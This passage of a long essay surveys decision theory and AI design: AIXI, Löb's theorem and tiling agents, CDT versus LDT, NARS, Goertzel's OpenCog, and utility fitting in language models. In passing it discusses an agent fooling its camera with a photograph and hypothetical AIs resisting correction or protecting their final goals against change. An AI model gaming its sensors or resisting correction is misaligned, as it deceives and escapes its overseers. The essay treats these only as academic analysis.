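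The extension makes the agent's goals more flexible but does not put the agent inside its world. A history consists of actions and percepts, so the utility function can score only what the agent does and perceives. If the designers assign a high utility to camera images of dry streets, the agent might score just as well by putting a photograph of dry streets in front of the camera as by keeping the streets dry.

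### Choosing the best program once

A self-improving system that began with a faulty decision theory could perhaps find the fault and fix it. *Naive Decision Theory*, an online post by the user snarles, proposes a simple way to do this. The AI makes only one decision, which program to replace itself with. For every program up to a certain size, it predicts the state of the universe at some remote date, such as 10 billion years from now, if it installed that program. It then installs the one with the highest predicted utility. The predictions account for any later rewrites by the new program. The proposal assumes that no other agent in the universe can modify itself. If it worked, the designers would not need a sophisticated decision theory, because the AI would choose whatever program dealt best with the situations it was going to meet.

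A commenter called cousin_it replied with a hypothetical case of extortion. A million years ago, an alien AI predicted that humans would build an AI of this kind, and committed itself to a mutually destructive war unless our AI hands over 99% of its resources. When our AI starts up, it infers that the alien AI exists and chooses a program that surrenders, because surrendering is better than war. But the alien AI made the threat only because it predicted this, and would have had no reason to threaten an AI that would refuse.

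In the alien example, the AI may be right about both physics and the aliens. Its expected utilities are correct partly because it acts on them, like a self-fulfilling prophecy. More computing power would not reveal an error, because the prediction that refusing leads to war would be true.

Snarles answered that we would probably have a million years or more before meeting anyone else, which would give the AI time to work out a better decision theory. Cousin_it replied that an AI built to assume it is alone might keep assuming so when alien ships arrived. It might also resist people who tried to correct it, because it would calculate that their changes would make it worse. Another participant suggested dropping the assumption and letting the AI's probability model include other agents. That would help the AI prepare for agents it hasn't met. But it would not help against a threat that depended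 on a prediction made long before the AI existed, unless the AI took account of how its decision procedure had affected the prediction.

Copies of an AI cause a similar problem. If the universe is infinite, it may contain many copies of the same AI, and one that treats the other copies' choices as fixed may end up fighting them when they could all have cooperated.

The proposal also requires an impossible amount of computation. There are about 10^241 possible programs of 100 bytes, and the AI would have to predict the next 10 billion years for each of them, including every later rewrite. One participant pointed out that if the AI ignored the later rewrites, it could not claim to have found the best program. Another thought the method would work in principle but would be hard to approximate. This is a more serious criticism, because any real system would have to approximate it.

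### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Even an AI with nothing wrong with its decision theory may be unable to justify handing control to a successor. Suppose the reservoir program acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, using a formal system T, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof. It considers installing a faster program that follows the same rule and also uses T. The old program can't check every action in advance, because if it could, it would have little need of a successor. It therefore needs a general argument:

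1. The new program will do something only if T proves that it is safe.
2. If T proves that something is safe, then it is safe.
3. So whatever the new program does will be safe.

The second step causes a problem, even though the old program already relies on T whenever it acts. According to a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, if T proves "if T proves S, then S" for some statement S, then T proves S itself.

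The proof uses a statement L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then S". Logicians have a standard method for constructing statements like this, which refer to their own provability. Suppose that T proves L. Then T proves "if T proves L, then S". T can also prove that it proves L, because checking a proof is a mechanical task, so T proves S. T can formalize this reasoning, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves S". We assumed that T proves "if T proves S, then S", so T proves "if T proves L, then S". This is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and therefore it proves S.

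Let S be "opening the gates during the festival downstream is safe", and suppose S is false. If T could prove step 2 for every action, it could prove it for this one, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove S. A system that can prove its own proofs of safety reliable can therefore prove that any action is safe. So if T proves only true statements, it cannot prove step 2 for every action.

The old program could still approve a successor with a weaker formal system that T can prove reliable. But that successor could approve only something weaker still. If the first program has ten such levels, the chain can run for about ten successors, each able to prove less than the last. MIRI researchers wanted agents that could approve successors as strong as themselves indefinitely. They called these tiling agents because the same pattern repeats in each generation, like tiles on a floor.

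Löb's theorem applies only to blanket trust based on proof. The old program could check each of the new program's proofs as it arrived, though this would take time. It could also test the new program on past floods and accept it on statistical evidence, as engineers do with most software. But statistical evidence is a weak guide to situations unlike the tests, and a small risk of error at each rewrite adds up. If each approval is 99% reliable and errors are independent, the chance that 100 approvals are all correct is about 37%.

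### What a causal decision theorist would build

Let's now suppose that the AI can evaluate successors without difficulty and that its only fault is that it follows CDT. Whether CDT is faulty is disputed, and the usual test case is Newcomb's problem, which *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses at length. One box contains $1,000. A second box contains $1 million if a very reliable predictor has forecast that the agent will take only that box, and nothing otherwise. CDT recommends taking both boxes, because the choice cannot affect what is already in them. Agents that follow CDT therefore usually leave with $1,000, while those that take only the second box usually leave with $1 million.

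A defender of CDT can say that the predictor is rewarding irrationality. But decision theorists have constructed other cases, in which CDT leads an agent to buy something at an expected loss. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the agent may buy at most one. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the agent would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. At least one box must contain $3, so the agent must think that one of them has at least an even chance of containing it. By CDT, that box is worth at least $1.50, so the agent buys a box for $1. But whichever box it buys has only a 25% chance of containing $3, so the agent loses 25 cents on average.

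A CDT agent that expects to meet predictors has a reason to change itself. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem will examine the agent's program tomorrow, becoming a one-boxer today will cause the predictor to put $1 million in the box. If the predictor examined the program yesterday, the change can't affect what is in the box and would only lose the agent $1,000. So a CDT agent that rewrites itself at 7 a.m. will choose a successor that takes account of its influence on predictions made after 7 a.m. but not on those made earlier. Critics of CDT call this successor Son-of-CDT.

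If a prediction won't be updated when a successor takes over, a CDT agent sees no benefit in a successor that gives up money because of that prediction. It therefore has no reason to choose one that follows LDT in such cases, even though LDT agents get more money in Newcomb's problem. For the same reason, Son-of-CDT can still give in to a blackmailer who studied the original program before it was rewritten. People sometimes assume that the successor would follow LDT because they overlook the timing of the prediction. One participant in an online discussion argued that an AI that wants to make paperclips would surely hand over to an LDT agent if LDT agents make more of them, but he later saw that he had assumed the predictor would update its forecast.

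### Nine dollars and ninety-nine cents

In a public Facebook discussion in 2018, the AI researcher Michael Cohen said he was more than 99% sure that things would go well if people built a superintelligent CDT agent with the right goals. He agreed with MIRI about almost everything else, but thought its researchers should spend less time on decision theory and more on problems such as how to specify goals about the outside world. He argued that the agent wouldn't follow CDT for long anyway, and that if he trusted the agent, he could trust the successor it chose.

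Yudkowsky replied with an example based on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose the proposer follows CDT and knows that the other player, an LDT agent, will refuse any offer below $9.99. The proposer will offer $9.99 and keep a cent, because a lower offer would leave it with nothing. The LDT agent adopted its policy because it foresaw this.

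LDT agents need not treat each other this way. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, part of an online reference work, mentions refusing an offer of $4 out of $10 with a probability of 17%. If $5 is the fair share, this makes sense because a proposer who tries to keep $6 will get only $4.98 on average, slightly less than by offering $5. This policy discourages greed without wasting every deal in which the players disagree slightly about what is fair.

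Cohen then asked whether a CDT agent that was free to modify itself could become unexploitable before any such adversary appeared. Yudkowsky said no, because the CDT agent would predict that the LDT agent would ignore the attempt and keep refusing less than $9.99 from whatever the CDT agent built. Comparing what two possible successors would earn shows that whether he is right depends on what the LDT agent's policy responds to.

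| Successor | LDT agent's policy already fixed | LDT agent responds to the successor's program |
|---|---|---|
| Will offer up to $9.99 | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Never offers more than $5 | $0 | $5 |

In the first column, the CDT agent does better to build the weak successor, and the LDT agent can set its policy in advance because it predicts this. In the second column, the CDT agent builds the stubborn successor because this causes the LDT agent to accept $5. Yudkowsky assumes the first column and Cohen the second.

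Cohen's main objection was that the LDT agent has no good way to decide which agents count as the CDT agent's successors, because an AI's actions affect in countless ways which other agents come to exist. If the LDT agent bullies every agent created after some CDT agent existed, it will bully everyone, because some humans have followed CDT. If it bullies only agents that a CDT agent created on purpose, it will still bully an LDT system whose engineers followed CDT, or had parents who did, so giving our AI a different decision theory wouldn't protect it. Yudkowsky answered that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm that CDT agents would tend to build, and is as well defined as CDT. Cohen wasn't convinced, because what a CDT agent builds depends on which adversaries it expects, and it will build whatever kind of agent it expects them to treat fairly.

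He later added an objection based on MIRI's own standards. Yudkowsky and Soares regard a decision problem as fair only if the outcome depends on how the agent behaves in that problem, and they do not fault a decision theory for doing badly in unfair ones. Otherwise, someone could refute any theory by imagining a person who punishes its followers. Punishing a successor because of who built it seems unfair in this sense. A defender of Yudkowsky could reply that the LDT agent is responding to how the successor will behave, but this reply works only if the successor really is weak, which is the point in dispute.

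Linda Linsefors, another participant, pointed out that the LDT agent would need to know the successor's history. The successor might hide its origin, or at least make it uncertain. Suppose the LDT agent isn't sure whether it faces a weak proposer or a stubborn one. If it accepts $5, it gets that amount from either. If it demands $9.99, it gets $9.99 from the weak one and nothing from the stubborn one. It should therefore make the demand only if it is more than about 50% sure that the proposer is weak. The successor only needs to keep the LDT agent from becoming that sure, though this may be difficult if the LDT agent can read its program or infer its origin from other evidence.

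Cohen's last objection doesn't rely on any of these details. If the CDT agent is the first superintelligence and wants to protect humanity, it will have to prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival. If it succeeds, it won't meet an LDT agent that can exploit it, and if it fails, we will have worse problems than its decision theory. This is persuasive about rivals on Earth, but it doesn't address agents that already exist elsewhere, such as cousin_it's aliens. Some of Cohen's critics believe that cooperating with such agents could be worth more than everything the AI could achieve locally. Cohen thinks our choices can't affect agents with whom we have no causal contact, because that would amount to changing mathematics. His critics reply that they aren't claiming to change mathematics, just as someone who decides not to walk off a cliff isn't claiming to change a future that physics has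 already determined.

The two were closer on what to build first. Yudkowsky thought that a CDT agent could plausibly carry out a limited task if it considered only things nearby in space, time and probability, was not superintelligent in every field, and could not freely modify itself. But he wanted its designers to understand LDT so they would know which restrictions it needed. Similarly, he would trust a programmer who chose the simpler of two sorting algorithms because it is easier to debug, but not one who chose it because they couldn't understand the other. His argument is a version of the claim that designers need decision theory, and it could be true even if Cohen is right about the ultimatum game.

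Neither side yet has a complete theory to put into a machine. Advocates of CDT disagree about how to define the probabilities of an act's causal effects, and Cohen notes that nobody has fully defined an agent that follows functional decision theory. *Functional Decision Theory* has also had a poor reception among philosophers. A referee for a philosophy journal, who published his report as *On Functional Decision Theory*, writes that the editors rejected the paper because it still had serious problems after a round of revisions.

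### Why the Singularity Institute put decision theory first

The Singularity Institute expected a seed AI to replace its own faulty components, so it isn't obvious why its researchers thought they had to get decision theory right beforehand. People close to the institute have given several explanations.

Self-improvement may not lead to the decision theory we want. A decision theory is a fixed point of self-improvement if an agent that uses it sees no reason to replace it. If there is only one fixed point, the starting theory hardly matters. But LDT and Son-of-CDT both seem to be fixed points, so the designers' initial choice of theory could have permanent effects, as their choice of goals could.

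A second explanation is that designers can reason more easily about an AI that has no need to change. Suppose they prove that an AI's search for new programs can't produce a dangerous one, but the proof assumes that the search stops after 100 rounds. If more rounds give better results, the AI may raise the limit, and the proof will no longer apply. Similarly, if an AI replaces its decision theory, any conclusions that depended on the old one become unreliable. An AI that already had the best decision theory would have no reason to replace it, except in unusual cases, such as an environment that rewards the AI simply for rewriting itself.

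Rob Bensinger of MIRI justifies research on decision theory with a form of the argument from confusion that Rice and Manheim recorded, and he cites the strange recommendations of CDT and its main rival as evidence of that confusion. His reason has little to do with what AIs might choose. He says the main purpose was never to stop people from installing CDT, and that it would be fine for good reasoning to arise in an AI by accident. Others describe the work as part of the research on tiling and embedded agency, because an agent that is part of its world and approves its own successors must have some way of evaluating its choices.

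Wei Dai, who devised a member of the LDT family called updateless decision theory, would have preferred to let the AI solve the problem. He wants it to consider the question as a philosopher would and adopt whatever theory it finds most convincing, rather than use its present decision theory to choose a new one, which is how CDT leads to Son-of-CDT. Yudkowsky opposed leaving philosophical questions to a machine. Dai recognises that the AI might do philosophy badly, but he worries less about its choosing CDT than about subtler errors. For example, an AI that spends a long time simulating a rival may give the rival a reason to commit to accepting only a very favourable deal. Each side then has an incentive to commit first, perhaps before it has thought carefully, which researchers call a commitment race.

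### Whether decision theories converge

Beliefs about ordinary facts tend to converge as people get more evidence. Two engineers who disagree about how often a river floods should agree more closely after a century of records. Values needn't converge, because an agent that wants paperclips can learn everything there is to know and still want them. In a later online discussion of the institute's reasons, one participant suggested that decision theory is more like values, because CDT agents and evidential decision theorists would modify themselves into different kinds of agent. If so, designers might want an AI that avoids acting on controversial principles of decision theory and helps people work out which ones they endorse.

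Another participant found this very implausible. He asked whether there was no sense in which greater intelligence leads an agent to cooperate with copies of itself. The usual test is the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which two identical agents each choose whether to cooperate. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The first participant agreed that CDT agents would modify themselves to cooperate with their twins, but only with twins whose choices their commitment could causally affect.

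The second participant then compared decision theories to starting beliefs in probability. Two people who start with different beliefs will usually converge as evidence accumulates, unless one of them starts by giving the truth a probability of zero. Decision theories might similarly fall into a few groups, with convergence within each group but not between them. He guessed that all real minds would fall into the same group, but said he wasn't confident and that nobody had studied the question. The example of Son-of-CDT supports the idea of groups. It would agree with an LDT agent about every prediction made after it was created, but no further evidence would change its mind about the earlier ones.

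There is now a little experimental evidence about language models. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, became more sympathetic to CDT, even in abstract discussion, after reinforcement learning in twin prisoner's dilemmas. The experimenters call this an initial demonstration and want to measure the effect in more realistic settings. Kimi had no chance to rewrite its own decision procedure during the training, so the experiment doesn't test what a self-improving system would eventually choose. But it suggests that developers could unintentionally influence where such a system starts, which matters if there is more than one fixed point.

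## Designs that reject decision theory, and what their builders argue

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, doesn't consider AIXI intelligent. He defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources, and AIXI has unlimited time to compute. He defended this view to Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute, in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012). Wang's own program, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), chooses what to do without calculating expected utility.

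Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, uses probability theory in his designs but argues that the mathematical case for building a mind around it assumes unlimited computation. Wang's objection, if correct, would make decision theory the wrong foundation for an intelligent machine, while Goertzel's would mean only that the usual theorems don't show it is a good one.

### Too little knowledge and too little time

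According to Wang (2021), in *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning*, a system has insufficient knowledge when it meets new problems for which it has neither a ready-made procedure nor training data. It has insufficient resources when problems can arrive at any moment, each with its own deadline. Such a system has to deal with each problem as it comes, with whatever knowledge and time it has.

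Wang and Hammer (2015), in *Assumptions of Decision-Making Models in AGI* (artificial general intelligence), argue that decision theory makes four assumptions that fail under these conditions. One is that the agent has a list of possible actions and only needs to pick the best. In practice, thinking of a good option is often harder than recognising it. A disused canal might carry floodwater away from both the farms and the town, but the reservoir program can't calculate the expected utility of opening the canal until it has identified that option.

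Decision theory also assumes the agent has a probability for every state that an action could lead to. A general-purpose system will have information about only some of the consequences, and its beliefs may contain undetected contradictions. The theory requires a single function that scores every state, but a general-purpose system has several goals, which conflict and change over time. Finally, the theory assumes the agent can finish the calculation in time, but even an algorithm that computer scientists consider efficient may miss a deadline.

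Decision theorists have extended the theory to deal with some of these problems, but Wang and Hammer reply that none of the extensions gives up all four assumptions. They also deny that decision theory is an ideal for real systems to approach, because deciding well with enough resources and deciding well without them are different problems. For example, the reservoir program might do best to request a survey of the valley if it has a month, but to open the gates if it has only ten minutes.

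A decision theorist can answer that thinking is itself an action, and that the system should stop thinking when it expects to gain less from more thought than it would lose by delaying. But working out that expected gain also takes time, and so does deciding whether to work it out. At some point, the system has to follow a rule that it hasn't evaluated. Its designers could still be right to judge that rule by expected utility, but the system can't apply that standard to every decision it makes.

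### How NARS chooses

NARS attaches two numbers to each of its beliefs. Suppose it has *w* pieces of evidence about a statement, of which *w*⁺ are favourable. The frequency *f* and confidence *c* are

f = w⁺/w and c = w/(w + k)

where *k* is a positive constant. Wang (2010), in *Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL) Specification*, calls *k* a "personality parameter" and thinks it is hard to say which value is best. According to López-Astorga (2026), the most common choice is 1. If holding the water has turned out well in 3 of 4 seasons, then f = 3/4 and c = 4/5.

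The system needs the second number to learn. Records of 3 successes in 4 attempts and 300 in 400 have the same frequency, but one more failure lowers the first to 0.6 and the second only to 0.748. Wang (2011) argues that a system open to new evidence needs at least two numbers for each belief, because a single degree of belief doesn't contain the information needed to revise it.

To choose between statements, NARS combines the two numbers into an expectation:

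e = c(f − 0.5) + 0.5

For 3 successes in 4 attempts, the expectation is e = 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.7. With no evidence, e is 0.5, and it moves towards the observed frequency as evidence accumulates.

| Favourable evidence | f | c | e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 300 of 400 | 0.75 | 0.998 | 0.749 |

*PLN and NARS* (2024), which compares Wang's system with one of Goertzel's, instead multiplies frequency by confidence, which would give 0.6 when 3 of 4 observations support a statement. The product is 0 both when there is no evidence and when all the evidence is against the statement, so it can't distinguish ignorance from strong evidence against it.

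*DriftScript* (2026) describes a current version of NARS that carries out an operation when its expectation exceeds a threshold set by the user. With an expectation of 0.7, the operation would go ahead at a threshold of 0.65 but not at 0.75. The value of *k* can also change the decision. In the 1993 paper *Belief Revision in Probability Theory*, Wang used k = 2, which lowers the expectation for 3 of 4 to 0.667. The notes for his course *Artificial General Intelligence* include the question of when a perfect record of *n* out of *n* should beat 19 out of 20, with the answer that it depends on *k*. By the formula above, the perfect record wins from n = 7 if k is 1, and from n = 10 if k is 2.

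NARS finds possible actions by reasoning backwards from its goals. If it wants the fields watered in summer and believes that a full reservoir would make this possible, it may also adopt the goal of filling the reservoir. Wang and Hammer measure how desirable a goal S is by imagining a statement D, which means that all the system's goals have been achieved. The desirability of S is the frequency and confidence of "if S, then D". The system never has to spell out D. In the simplest case, it counts how many consequences of S are good for its goals and how many are bad.

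Suppose NARS has considered only the farms and counts 3 good consequences of holding the water and 1 bad one. The expectation is 0.7, so it prepares to hold it. It then considers the town and finds 4 more consequences, all bad. When it pools the evidence, 3 of the 8 consequences are good, so the expectation falls to 0.39 and NARS drops the goal. If the deadline had come before it considered the town, it would have held the water. Wang and Hammer accept that NARS can treat the same problem differently at different times, because it considers only as many possibilities as its resources allow.

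### How far NARS departs from decision theory

*NARS as an AGI*, another set of Wang's course notes, states that frequency and confidence together can't be reduced to a probability. But for a single statement with counted evidence, the expectation formula simplifies to (w⁺ + k/2)/(w + k). When k = 2, this is Laplace's rule of succession, which follows from probability theory if every possible frequency is equally likely before any evidence arrives. A Bayesian (someone who represents beliefs as probabilities and updates them on evidence) who uses this rule also has to remember two numbers, the counts of successes and failures.

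NARS and Bayesian systems diverge when they draw conclusions from other conclusions. A Bayesian's probabilities must all be consistent with each other, but NARS evaluates each belief on the evidence it has for that belief, and tolerates contradictions until it happens to compare the beliefs concerned. The two approaches also favor simple hypotheses for different reasons. AIXI treats them as more likely to be true, whereas Wang and Hammer prefer them only because they take less effort to use.

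Wang and Hammer maintain that when all the actions are known and only one can be chosen, NARS will choose the same one as decision theory. In the reservoir example, two of ten seasons bring floods. Holding the water turns out well in the other eight, so counting seasons gives holding an expectation of 0.77. Expected utility favours releasing the water, because one flood does far more harm than holding the water does good in a dry season. To make the same choice, NARS would have to account for how much good or harm each outcome does, as well as how often it occurs.

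NARS could reach the same answer if a flood counted as several bad consequences. Compared with releasing, holding gains 6 in a dry season and loses 50 in a flood, so a designer might count each flood as eight bad consequences. Ten seasons with two floods then give 8 good consequences and 16 bad ones, for an expectation of 0.34. With one flood, there are 9 good and 8 bad, for an expectation of 0.53. If the threshold is 0.5, NARS holds the water when floods come one year in ten but not when they come two years in ten, which are also the choices that maximize expected utility.

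However, the designer got the number eight from the utilities. Wang could reply that NARS might discover for itself that a flood destroys houses, crops and roads, and count each separately. That would fit Wang and Hammer's claim that a system should work out how desirable things are rather than receive a finished utility function. But something in the system still has to determine how much a house matters compared with a harvest, and if that weighting is wrong, NARS will make the wrong decision for much the same reason as an expected-utility maximiser would.

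### Definitions and changing goals

Muehlhauser thought Wang's definition of intelligence made little difference to the argument about advanced AI. His own definition, the ability to use resources efficiently to achieve goals, could cover both NARS and an approximation of AIXI. Wang answered that such a broad definition covers systems with too little in common to support any interesting conclusion. He argued that most of what Muehlhauser said about AIXI had hardly any relevance to NARS, which doesn't approximate AIXI.

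They also disagreed about whether an advanced system would have stable goals. According to Wang, a system derives new goals from its beliefs, which may be wrong or incomplete, so a derived goal can conflict with the goal it came from. For example, NARS might adopt the goal of keeping the reservoir full to help farmers, and still pursue it when the farmers need the water.

Muehlhauser agreed that a system's intermediate goals will change, but argued that an advanced system would protect its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them. This gives the system a reason to resist changes it recognises as threats to those goals. Wang and Hammer doubt that a system with limited resources can always check its actions against such goals. Both views could be right about different systems, since a system with more knowledge and time could check more of its actions.

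### What NARS has done

Wang and his colleagues have applied NARS to several practical problems. *Selected Papers of Pei Wang* lists work on warning drivers of collisions, in a NASA Jet Propulsion Laboratory project, and, with Cisco, on detecting unusual events in cities. Both projects combined NARS with other techniques, so the success of either wouldn't by itself show how much NARS contributed. A third project tested how well Wang's logic could express and reason about medical diagnosis.

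Researchers are still developing NARS. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) presents a benchmark for translating reasoning problems from ordinary language into programs for OpenNARS for Applications, a practical version of NARS. The software runs each program, and a fixed rule converts the result into one of three labels. The researchers kept only the problems whose label matched the known answer, so the benchmark is a useful test of whether another system can translate problems correctly, but it can't measure how often NARS reasons correctly.

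In 2025, Wang published a second edition of his book on the logic of NARS, and he and Kristinn Thórisson argued that the system is neither symbolic, like traditional logic programs, nor subsymbolic, like neural networks. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 2026 book in Chinese whose title translates as *Intelligence Theory: The Logic of Adaptation*.

These applications fall far short of general intelligence. Each concerns one kind of problem, and a convincing demonstration would need a single copy of NARS to learn many unrelated kinds. Large language models, which also have no explicit decision-theoretic core, already handle a much wider range of tasks. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, says that neural networks trained with ever more data and computing power have dominated recent AI. But he thinks designs such as NARS and Goertzel's could be valuable in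 autonomous agents, where the demand for data and energy becomes a serious limit.

Wang and Hammer set out to show only that someone can write decision-making rules that don't rely on the four assumptions and run them on a computer, and NARS does show this. It doesn't show that the rules are good enough to produce general intelligence. If NARS failed, that wouldn't vindicate decision theory, because Wang could be right about the theory's flaws and still have chosen a poor replacement.

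### Goertzel's case against a privileged theory

Goertzel debated the foundations of reasoning with Muehlhauser (2012) in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*. Supporters of probability theory often cite de Finetti's Dutch book argument or a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox, which shows that any measure of plausibility that meets certain conditions must follow the laws of probability. One condition is that different ways of reaching the same conclusion must give the same answer. For example, the reservoir program mustn't estimate a flood risk of 0.1 when it considers rainfall before snow depth and 0.2 when it considers the same information in the reverse order.

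Goertzel considers this condition sensible but impossible for a real mind to meet in general. Even 30 yes-or-no facts can combine in about a billion ways, and a general intelligence has beliefs about far more than 30 things. He concludes that minds with strictly limited computing power will violate the assumptions of Cox's theorem and de Finetti's argument, so these results don't establish how such minds should reason.

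Goertzel's alternative is to use several methods together. OpenCog, the design he was working on in 2012, includes Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), a system he invented to combine logic with probability. Another component learns programs and favours short ones, an idea from Solomonoff. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), Goertzel argues that general intelligence with limited resources relies heavily on "cognitive synergy", in which different kinds of learning share partial results and help each other when one gets stuck. Bennett describes a successor, OpenCog Hyperon, as combining PLN, neural networks and a shared store of knowledge.

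Goertzel also objects to giving a machine a single utility function. He would have an early system pursue several objectives at once, including joy, growth and choice, and more concrete goals such as "survival and safety for humans". Like Wang, he expects goals to change with experience. He suggested to Muehlhauser that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so real minds may have to depend partly on processes without explicit goals. Such minds may then drift from some goals towards others. He had a strong intuition that a highly intelligent system would drift away from a goal as stupid as reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse, but admitted he had no rigorous argument for this.

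His designs don't yet provide much evidence that he is right. In 2012 he estimated that OpenCog was perhaps half implemented, and in 2021 he wrote that nobody had built a machine with human-level general intelligence. He said that OpenCog and its predecessors had supported some practical applications, but that most of the experiments were meant to help understand the problem rather than to produce impressive results.

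### Whether "approximation" helps a designer

Muehlhauser accepted that nobody has infinite computing power, but argued that probability theory is an ideal that finite minds can approximate. He would build an AI from computable approximations of Solomonoff's prediction method and Bayesian decision theory. He thought science had succeeded because it approximates probability theory better than faith or tradition does. Goertzel found this account of science naive. He also pointed out that no theorem identifies the best way to reason with severely limited resources, so Muehlhauser had no mathematical reason to think the best way would use probability explicitly.

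When a problem is well defined, an engineer can use decision theory to decide how much computation to do. Suppose the reservoir program estimates the probability of a flood by simulating seasons with its weather model, which implies a probability of 0.1. The better act changes at 0.107, only 0.007 away. With 100 simulations, the typical error is about 0.03, which is far too large to settle the decision. With 10,000, it is about 0.003, which is usually good enough.

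But getting closer to the ideal in one respect can make decisions worse. Suppose the program puts the probability of a flood at 0.1 when it is 0.2, and the value of a flood at −150 when it is −50. It scores holding the water at −6 and releasing it at 3.6, so it correctly releases the water. If an engineer fixes only the estimate of damage, holding scores 4 and the program wrongly holds the water, which is worse by 5.2 on average.

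The idea of approximation can also become so broad that it rules out almost nothing. Goertzel's 2021 paper describes practical AI as a series of stages, each with a starting state, a choice of action, an immediate reward and a rule for what happens next. This description fits simple programs that always take the best immediate reward, as well as OpenCog and Hutter's computable version of AIXI. Goertzel even describes the component that allocates OpenCog's processor time and memory as designed to match the expected utility of giving them to each item. So Goertzel, who criticises single-utility maximisers, can describe his own design as a scaled-down relative of AIXI.

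Goertzel still finds the comparison with the ideal useful because it leads him to ask which shortcuts suit real agents' goals and environments. The ideal doesn't answer that question, because an ideal reasoner needs no shortcuts. Muehlhauser's claim is therefore most informative when he can name a particular approximation, a way to measure its error, and a reason to expect that less error will mean better decisions. Otherwise, a designer could accept probability theory as the ideal and still build almost anything, including NARS.

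### What designers need to understand

Wang and Goertzel mostly dispute the claim that a machine's architecture should be based on decision theory. Rob Bensinger's argument from confusion doesn't depend on that claim. In a 2018 statement that Rice and Manheim quote, he says MIRI is studying puzzles, such as those about coordination, that reveal gaps in our understanding of good reasoning, and isn't trying to make AI systems "decision-theoretic".

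Bensinger compares this to probability theory. Engineers who don't understand probability might still use trial and error to build a machine that reasons well about uncertainty, just as evolution produced humans. But they would struggle to predict which designs would work, or to find out why one failed.

A machine-learning researcher replied that updateless decision theory and logical induction (a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them) have little to do with understanding AlphaGo or OpenAI Five. AlphaGo is the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, and OpenAI Five played the video game Dota 2. He said ordinary machine-learning thinking explains these systems better and claimed, with less confidence, that it would also better explain the first powerful AI systems.

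Another participant answered that older theories, such as probability theory, game theory and causal decision theory, contribute a great deal to understanding how to build such systems. AlphaGo, for example, searched through possible sequences of moves and used neural networks to estimate its chance of winning. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the probability of winning is the expected utility. AlphaGo therefore provides some evidence that classical decision theory is useful to designers, but no evidence that they need the newer theories MIRI was developing.

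Rice and Manheim separate several objections to the research that people often treat as one. Rohin Shah expects MIRI's theories to remain too imprecise for engineers to build one layer of work on another. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, sees reasons to expect the details of good reasoning to be messy, which would also suit Goertzel's mixture of methods. Daniel Dewey, then at Open Philanthropy, doubts that even a precise theory would help, because it might take too many resources to apply to a practical system. Wei Dai worries that the research could speed up the development of powerful AI more than it improves safety, and he cited this as a reason for giving up his own work on decision theory.

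The first three objections are strongest against the hope of building an agent directly from a theory, and matter less if the aim is only to become less confused. Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, said in 2018 that he didn't believe there was one true decision theory or even one true notion of intelligence. He worked on the subject because he was still confused about it. Critics can accept that people are confused but doubt that this research is the best remedy. Rice and Manheim report the argument that work on machine-learning safety, or even cognitive psychology, might clear up the same confusion.

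The machine-learning researcher said he would count himself wrong if the study of embedded agency significantly influenced the first powerful AI systems. The success of language models, which owe little to that work, supports his forecast so far. But Bensinger's concern was that developers would build powerful AI without being able to predict or repair what it did. He didn't predict that they would need better theory to build it, so the fact that they can build it without that theory doesn't answer his concern.

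## Tests of whether language models behave like expected-utility maximisers

Large language models have become broadly capable without any part designed to compute expected utility. Developers first train a neural network to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the word that came next. This teaches the network to answer questions, write programs and translate, although it never has to choose an action or value an outcome during this training.

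The strongest current models write software, prove new mathematical results and complete computing tasks that would take a skilled person many hours. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes that this amounts to general intelligence, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence.

If language models are general enough to count as generally intelligent, they are a counterexample to the claim that designers must build a decision-theoretic core into an intelligent machine. But training might have produced such a core unintentionally, and the models might behave like expected-utility maximisers with or without one.

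Developers also train most language models further with reinforcement learning, which does maximise expected reward. Suppose a model checks its work on half of its maths problems and guesses on the rest. It is right 80% of the time when it checks and 50% when it guesses, and each right answer earns a reward of 1, so its expected reward is 0.65. Training makes checking more common because it earns more reward, and once the model checks 90% of the time, its expected reward is 0.77. But the model may have gained only a habit of checking. It needn't store the figures of 80% and 50%, or have reward as a goal, just as the second reservoir program could follow its threshold without storing any utilities. Researchers have to study the trained model itself to learn what, if anything, it maximises.

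### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. Each question asked which of two events the model would prefer, and the model had to answer "A" or "B". They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options and averaged the answers.

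They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they gave each event *x* an average utility μ_x and a variance σ_x², which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

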